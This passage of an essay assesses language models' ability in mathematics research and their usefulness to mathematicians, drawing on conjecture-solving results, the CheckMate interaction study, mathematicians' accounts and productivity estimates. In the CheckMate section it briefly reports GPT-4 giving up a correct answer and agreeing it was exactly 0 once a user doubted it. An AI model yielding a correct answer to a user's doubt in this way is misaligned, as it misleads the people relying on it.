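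The proofs had a similar problem. Despite two rounds of filtering, a surprising number of the conjectures had already been settled, either in a revision of the same paper or in a later paper by other people. Nine of the proofs were of such conjectures, although three of the nine included an independent argument. Other proofs followed almost immediately from known results.

So the share of the 200 conjectures for which a model gave a correct, new and relevant answer is well below 60%, but nobody knows by how much. It could still be much higher than the 9% in OpenAI's release, because OpenAI's list consisted of major problems, whereas mathematicians often put a conjecture in a paper without having tried hard to prove it. GPT-5 Mini's advance ratings of how solvable the conjectures were were only weakly related to the results. Conjectures that a model went on to prove averaged 0.34, compared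 with 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved.

### Gowers's guess

Timothy Gowers, who co-signed the 2024 claim, took up a closely related question in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He wrote it in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One concerned how many people a group must have before colouring the link between every two of them, using k colours, always creates a triangle of a single colour. The number is three for one colour, six for two and 17 for three. OpenAI's model proved that it grows faster than any exponential function of k. Gowers had worked on this problem and hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

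He noticed that nearly all the famous AI results up to then were examples or counterexamples, including the unit distance and Jacobian results. But he doubted that models have a special talent for them, partly because it is hard to say what an example is. Vinogradov's theorem, for instance, states that every odd number beyond some point is a sum of three primes. Formally, this asserts that a number marking that point exists, but nobody would call the theorem an example, because all the work goes into finding the three primes.

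Gowers looked for an explanation in how models search. They know a great deal of mathematics and work fast, so they can try many ideas that a person would judge unlikely to succeed. This suits some ways of finding an example very well, such as running through the standard examples in a field or picking an object at random and proving that it probably works. Other ways require a sense of whether an attempt is making progress, which Gowers calls a "nose". For instance, a mathematician may start to prove something about an object before deciding what the object is, then choose its properties one at a time as the proof requires them. Gowers guessed that people would keep an advantage where there are too many paths to search and success depends on abandoning most of them early.

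His evidence was mostly his own experience. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often told him that it had reduced his question to a much narrower one. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. Jenne and colleagues similarly found that a typical unresolved attempt contained five to eight statements with proofs and seemed nearly finished, but longer attempts were no more likely to lead to a solution on the next pass. Some of the partial progress was real, however, since seven of GPT-6 Astra Pro's 11 proofs built on the earlier attempts.

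Their counterexamples also fit his account. A model classed about 60% of those from the first two passes as off-the-shelf, meaning a specialist would have them on a list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. On the third pass, five of the six needed a less obvious choice. However, the classification comes from a model, and the result would be the same whatever models are good at if nobody had tested the conjectures against standard examples.

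Gowers was cautious about the idea that models mainly find counterexamples, and later results are harder to fit with it. Counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results. djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples account for a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also confirmed a statement about every zero of a function rather than finding a counterexample.

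The Riemann proof doesn't refute Gowers's point about the nose, though, because Alpöge guided the search for months, and choosing which setting to try next is the kind of judgement Gowers had in mind. He said he would be convinced that models had this ability if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method he had never thought of trying. Nobody has read the Riemann proof yet, so nobody can say whether it is that surprising.

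Mathematicians already disagree about earlier results. The number theorist Arul Shankar thought the unit distance proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Gowers called the proof a milestone, but wrote in August that experts are often amazed by AI proofs at first, then decide that someone with the right small hint could have found the approach quite easily. He expected his post to be out of date soon and thought models would probably acquire the missing ability within a few years.

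### Did the scores predict this?

The sequence of events supports the view that a score of 91% on MATH was a sign that research ability was coming. Models did poorly on GSM8K and MATH in 2021, and the leading ones had mastered both by 2024. They reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO in 2025 and proved major theorems in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) compared the olympiad results to starting an ambitious college course and the first round of First Proof to finishing graduate school. Agarwal and Gaule found the same progression in people, whose olympiad scores helped predict their careers.

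Scores on different tests also tend to correlate. Desai and colleagues found this for reasoning and knowledge tests, and Dekoninck and colleagues found it for ArXivMath and FrontierMath. If one general ability explains most of this correlation, then GSM8K and MATH measured that ability until scores neared the maximum, and the ability kept growing until models could settle open conjectures.

The trouble with this argument is that almost everything about AI rose between 2021 and 2026. Computing budgets and user numbers would have predicted the Riemann proof equally well. Agarwal and Gaule could compare thousands of people with different scores, but here there is only one upward trend, which can't show whether mathematics tests carried any information of their own.

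The scores also leveled off before models showed that they could resolve open conjectures like these. GPT-5 was already within four points of the maximum on MATH-500 in 2025, so MATH could not have measured whatever changed before a model disproved the unit distance conjecture the following year.

Differences between companies' models, even large ones, were also a poor guide. In Huang and colleagues' tests on the hardest MATH problems, OpenAI's o1-mini beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 30 points. Less than two years later, Claude models contributed to both the Jacobian and the Riemann results. The 2024 gap existed mostly because o1-mini was a reasoning model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wasn't, and it closed when Anthropic trained reasoning models too. The 2021 forecasts for GSM8K and MATH had failed for much the same reason.

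Epoch AI's interview with Daniel Litt suggests why contest scores might be a poor guide to progress in research. Litt describes research as a skill with many dimensions, without the finite set of known techniques that is useful in contests. A model could then learn every contest technique and still lack most of what research requires. The systems that reached gold at the IMO in July 2025 got from there to a famous open problem in about ten months, which is faster than Litt's description would suggest, but nobody could have predicted from the scores whether it would take ten months or ten years.

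A proper test would need many models with different scores, all trying the same research problems with the same budget and amount of human help. The sample of 200 conjectures could be used for this if experts marked the answers and the models included weaker ones whose MATH scores still differ. Jenne and colleagues ran only three models, all from OpenAI, and gave the later ones the earlier ones' notes, so their results can't be used to compare models. It would be useful to test whether MATH scores predict the models' ranking on the research problems better than scores on an unrelated exam do.

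## CheckMate and daily use: usefulness with a mathematician involved

Most of the tests described so far have a model work on a problem alone and mark what it produces. They do not measure how much the model helps a mathematician who is still doing the work. A wrong proof may contain the idea she was missing, and a correct one may take her longer to check than writing her own. To measure usefulness, researchers have to watch people use the models, or at least ask them about it.

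### CheckMate

CheckMate is a website where people chat with a language model about a mathematics problem and then rate its replies. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an 18-day study that used it in April 2023. Frieder and Gowers were co-authors. The team recruited volunteers, ranging from undergraduates to professors, through a Cambridge mathematics mailing list, a forum for Lean users, and friends at other universities. The team stored no identifying information, so some of the 25 entries may have come from the same person.

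Each session went as follows.

1. The participant chose one of six undergraduate subjects, such as topology, and got a theorem to prove from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs.
2. They rated how confident they were of proving it alone.
3. They chatted with a model about it for up to 20 exchanges. Anyone who already knew the proof had to imagine what help they would once have wanted.
4. They rated every reply from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness, and again from 0 to 6 for how much it would help someone solve the problem.
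5. They did the same with two other models on different theorems, then ranked the three without knowing which was which.

The models were InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Participants ranked GPT-4 first most often and never ranked it last. That result is out of date because all three models are more than three years old, but the method would work with any model.

Across the 261 exchanges, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, so correctness accounts for about 69% of the variation in helpfulness. Some replies, though, were more or less helpful than their correctness scores would suggest. One GPT-4 reply got 2 for correctness, meaning several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and named the theorem the proof needed. Other replies were entirely correct but too long-winded to be much help. One participant who asked how to find a certain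 polynomial got a general guide to finding polynomials, starting with how to work out the degree.

In number theory, GPT-4's replies were on average less correct than ChatGPT's (3.15 against 3.55) but more helpful (3.54 against 3.25). Each average covers only five or six problems, so this pattern may be due to chance.

### A good plan with a missing 1

William Hart, a number theorist on the team, tried some of the same problems with GPT-4 himself. One task was to show that 1 + a<sup>n</sup> = 2<sup>m</sup> has no solutions in whole numbers when n and m are both greater than 1. GPT-4 began like this.

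1. Since 2<sup>m</sup> is even, a must be odd, so write a = 2k + 1.
2. Expand (2k + 1)<sup>n</sup>. The first two terms are 1 + 2kn and all the others are multiples of 4, so a<sup>n</sup> = 1 + 2kn + 4s for some whole number s.
3. Therefore 1 + 2kn + 4s = 2<sup>m</sup>.

Step 3 loses the 1 from 1 + a<sup>n</sup>. Hart thought a human reader might well overlook this. The mistake is dangerous because the false equation appears to finish the proof at once, since its left side is odd and its right side is even. But the same argument would also rule out n = 1, where 1 + 3 = 4 is a solution.

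With the 1 restored, the equation is 2 + 2kn + 4s = 2<sup>m</sup>. The right side is a multiple of 4, so kn must be odd, which rules out every even n. For odd n, if a is greater than 1, dividing 1 + a<sup>n</sup> by 1 + a gives an odd quotient greater than 1, which cannot divide a power of two.

Hart asked GPT-4 for the proof many times, and each attempt had a good plan but a different algebra mistake. A marker who wanted a complete proof would give every attempt zero. A number theorist could have corrected any of them in a few minutes, but a student might have believed the faulty algebra.

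In the main study, some participants who doubted that they could prove a theorem alone also gave full marks for correctness to wrong replies. One said afterwards that they were often too lazy to check long proofs, and noticed only when rereading a conversation that the model had given them a false estimate. The helpfulness ratings therefore measure how much help people thought they got, and the people who most needed help were the least able to judge it.

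### What people asked for

More than 90% of participants' first messages on a problem were requests for a definition, general questions about the surrounding mathematics, questions about a single step, or the whole problem pasted in. Only the pasted problem resembles a GSM8K or MATH question. Participants with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem.

The models gave some of their most helpful replies when asked for definitions. Later in a conversation, participants more often corrected the model or asked why it had taken a step. The models handled corrections badly, typically apologising and then repeating the mistake until the participant gave up. Collins and colleagues call these "frustration cycles".

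GPT-4 could also abandon a correct answer when questioned. Wenda Li, an expert in formal mathematics on the team, asked whether it was sure that (√2 − 2)² is greater than 0. The value is about 0.34, but GPT-4 apologised and said it was exactly 0. A benchmark that asks each question once can't detect either problem.

Two of the theorems also contained accidental mistakes, which the team left in to see what would happen. Experienced participants mostly seem to have corrected the statements in their heads without mentioning it. Mathematicians probably treat each other's small slips this way, and a model has to do the same to be pleasant to work with, but the models that attempted the 200 open conjectures sometimes did the opposite.

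### What mathematicians reported

CheckMate's participants were helping with a study, while mathematicians' accounts of their own work describe what they do when nobody has set them a problem. The dates of these accounts matter a great deal.

Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan had been experimenting with language models for three years when he wrote *Large Language Models in Math* (August 2025). He lists three things they were good for: writing code to test examples, finding papers that might be relevant, and helping with LaTeX typesetting. He found them unhelpful for proving things, reading papers, and learning mathematics directly.

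He explains that models help most where their output is easy to check. He can see whether a diagram looks right, and he can test a program on small cases he has already worked out by hand. Having a model write the code saves him perhaps half an hour on a program he will use once. It also leads him to look at examples he would otherwise have been too lazy to compute.

The literature search worked in a similar way. Pixton suspected that every connected network should have a natural space of polynomials attached to it, whose dimension is the number of spanning trees (the ways of keeping just enough links to hold the network together). This is hard to search for by keyword, but a model suggested a few papers that included exactly what he wanted. He had to read them himself because the models' summaries often got details wrong.

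Proofs were the opposite case. Pixton writes that a human proof usually has a few places where an error is likely, and the reader can see where they are, whereas any line of a model's proof might be wrong. One model's proof he saw split the problem into odd and even n, and the even case included the claim that n/2 is odd, which is false whenever n is a multiple of 4. He also thought that models only used standard techniques, so the best outcome was an uninteresting proof that he still had to check line by line.

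Pixton was using GPT-5, which already scored close to the maximum on MATH-500, and he acknowledged that models could solve a decent number of Olympiad problems. He still didn't want their proofs, and MATH doesn't test the three jobs he did give them.

The logician Joel David Hamkins was still dismissing the models in early 2026, but others had changed their minds by then. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026) gives a short timeline in which language models are "toys" in 2024, sometimes do useful things by early autumn 2025, and reach "holy god" in early 2026. The post is from October 2026, so the timeline is partly hindsight.

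Pixton (2026) was more restrained in an update that August. He thought 2026 was the year some of his conversations with models became a net gain for his understanding, though a fairly small one. For coding, he could now describe a computation in ordinary language and leave the rest to an agent, checking the result no more than he would check his own code. This saved some time but otherwise felt much the same as before.

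Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité uses models for much more. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), he describes asking them for references, explanations, code, counterexamples and proofs, and finally getting round to years of notes he had marked as interesting for later. When an argument looks promising, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't count agreement between models as confirmation, because their errors aren't independent. He worries about an extra assumption slipping in, or a theorem being applied where it doesn't hold, amid a lot of sensible mathematics. The First Proof referees found the same faults.

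Idrissi had seen little sign that models could build a theory over time or decide which results a paper should be organised around.

The advice on learning has changed most. In 2025 Pixton advised extreme caution when reading what models write on any unfamiliar subject, because the models became confused after a follow-up question or two. Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, advises people working on an open problem to let the models teach them everything they can about it and to push the models until they are stuck. Michael Freedman is a Fields Medallist who also works for an AI company, Logical Intelligence, so he has a stake in this. He thinks it makes little sense for people to clean up loose ends now, since models excel at it.

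Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, describes the same change without enthusiasm and compares AI to doping. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026) recalls that people first asked ChatGPT to check a bibliography or a calculation. Later they could ask it to do the calculation, or even to work out which one to do. Pixton's rule suggests that each step needs more checking than the one before, unless the models become more reliable at the same rate.

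These few people are not a representative sample, because mathematicians with strong feelings about AI are more likely to write about it. None of the accounts includes timed measurements.

### Ten times faster at half the job

dynomight gives a number, which is that AI makes the author around 50% more productive at doing mathematics. This seems low beside another statement in the same post, that AI can often do in a few minutes what would have taken the author hours. The explanation is that doing mathematics also includes thinking of theorems to prove, writing things down and reorganising them until they are clear, and AI is still bad at some of this. The post compares it to flying from London to Rome. A plane that went ten times faster wouldn't shorten the trip all that much, because the passenger still has to get to the airport and wait to board.

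The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a piece of work takes 20 hours, ten of them spent on proving and ten on everything else. If proving becomes ten times faster, it takes one hour, and the whole job takes 11. The speed-up is 20/11, or about 1.8. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With p = 0.5, even an instant proof (an infinite s) gives a speed-up of only 2. By the same formula, dynomight's 50% is what we would expect if AI made about 37% of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged.

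The example is optimistic because it leaves out the time to check the proof. If checking takes two hours and 20 minutes, the job takes 13 hours and 20 minutes instead of 11 hours, and the speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1.5. So the same 50% could come from a mathematician who spends half her time on proving and has to check the model's proofs.

Sometimes the model's proof is wrong, and the mathematician has spent time checking it and still has to do the proof. If a proof takes ten hours by hand, a model gets it right with probability q, and reading its attempt takes c hours, asking the model first saves 10q − c hours on average. With a one in three chance of success, asking saves time if checking takes two hours but not if it takes four. This may be the main reason Pixton and Idrissi behaved differently. The chance of success rose between 2025 and 2026, and Idrissi also lowers c by having other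 models look for mistakes first.

This calculation assumes that checking catches every error. A missed error can waste far more than ten hours, particularly if other work depends on the result.

The formula also assumes that the mathematician wants to do the same 20-hour job as before. dynomight doubts that this will last, and points out that if batteries cost 1% as much, we would find new uses for them and change how we generate power. Idrissi's old notes are a small example. Without AI he would probably never have returned to most of them, so a measure of hours saved would leave out that work.

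### Seven hours a week

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would be a speed-up of about 1.2, well below dynomight's 1.5.

The survey covers scientists in general, many of whom run experiments, so it doesn't measure how much time mathematicians save. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited people through online panels, which may have too many frequent AI users. The seven-hour figure also depends on each person's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe.

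The figures on checking are more interesting for mathematics. Hall quotes Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, as saying that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, someone who spends a quarter of them on checking gains a little over five.

Codreanu also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that checking means something different in each field. A biologist may have to run an experiment, while a mathematician or computer scientist has to review a proof or code. That should make checking easier in mathematics, especially if the proof is in Lean and somebody has checked the formal statement.

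Usage logs don't depend on what users remember. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields, including mathematics. Reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, scientists asked for clarification, checking or a revision, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise.

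The logs record what people asked for, but not how long they spent reading the answer or whether they used it. They also don't record whether a mathematician worked through a proof on paper and found it correct, or believed a wrong proof and closed the window. Both studies also come from companies that sell the products, Google for the first and OpenAI for the second.

### People who choose AI and people who are given it

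Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because early adopters of a new tool may be more productive anyway. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. In March 2026 the company recruited quantitative social scientists who weren't yet using coding agents and gave 400 randomly chosen participants two months of access to Claude Code. It then followed them and a control group for six months, along with about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use such tools.

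The early adopters produced more research than the non-adopters, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. In the randomized comparison, people with free access started 14% more projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this result about its own product.

The result isn't proof that the tool doesn't help. Six months is short for a social science paper, so the extra projects may still turn into publications. Many people in the control group also used AI. For data analysis, for example, 42% of those with free access used it, compared with 35% of the others, and a seven-point difference in use can't produce a large difference in output. Still, looking only at the early adopters would have given a much more favorable picture, and all the mathematicians' accounts above come from people who chose what to use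 and when.

### What a good test would record

The results may not carry over from social science to mathematics, but the method would. Mathematicians could also randomise individual tasks, which needs fewer people.

1. Each mathematician lists upcoming tasks, such as finding a reference, computing an example or proving a lemma, and labels each by type.
2. A coin flip decides whether they may use AI for a task.
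3. They log all the time they spend on it, with checking as a separate entry. Writing prompts and reading failed attempts count too.
4. Some months later, a specialist who doesn't know which tasks involved AI reviews the results and counts the errors that got through.

The task type matters because an average could hide a huge gain in coding and a loss in proving, which is roughly what Pixton would have recorded in 2025. Timing the checking separately would show whether the gain comes from better proofs or from more careless reading. The late review addresses a weakness in CheckMate, where people judged replies they couldn't always verify. Collins and colleagues suggested a similar remedy, sending the conversations to outside experts.

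Such a trial wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose that times for tasks of the same type typically differ by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 95 tasks with AI and 95 without. Nineteen mathematicians could supply these by doing ten tasks each. Researchers would need about 190 more tasks for each additional type of task they wanted a separate answer for.

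Randomising tasks works badly for work that takes months. Someone who has used AI to understand a subject still understands it when a later task has to be done without AI, and good ideas can't be randomly assigned. To study whole projects, researchers would have to randomise people, as Anthropic did, and then wait years for the papers. By then the models would be out of date, perhaps by as much as the ones in CheckMate are now.
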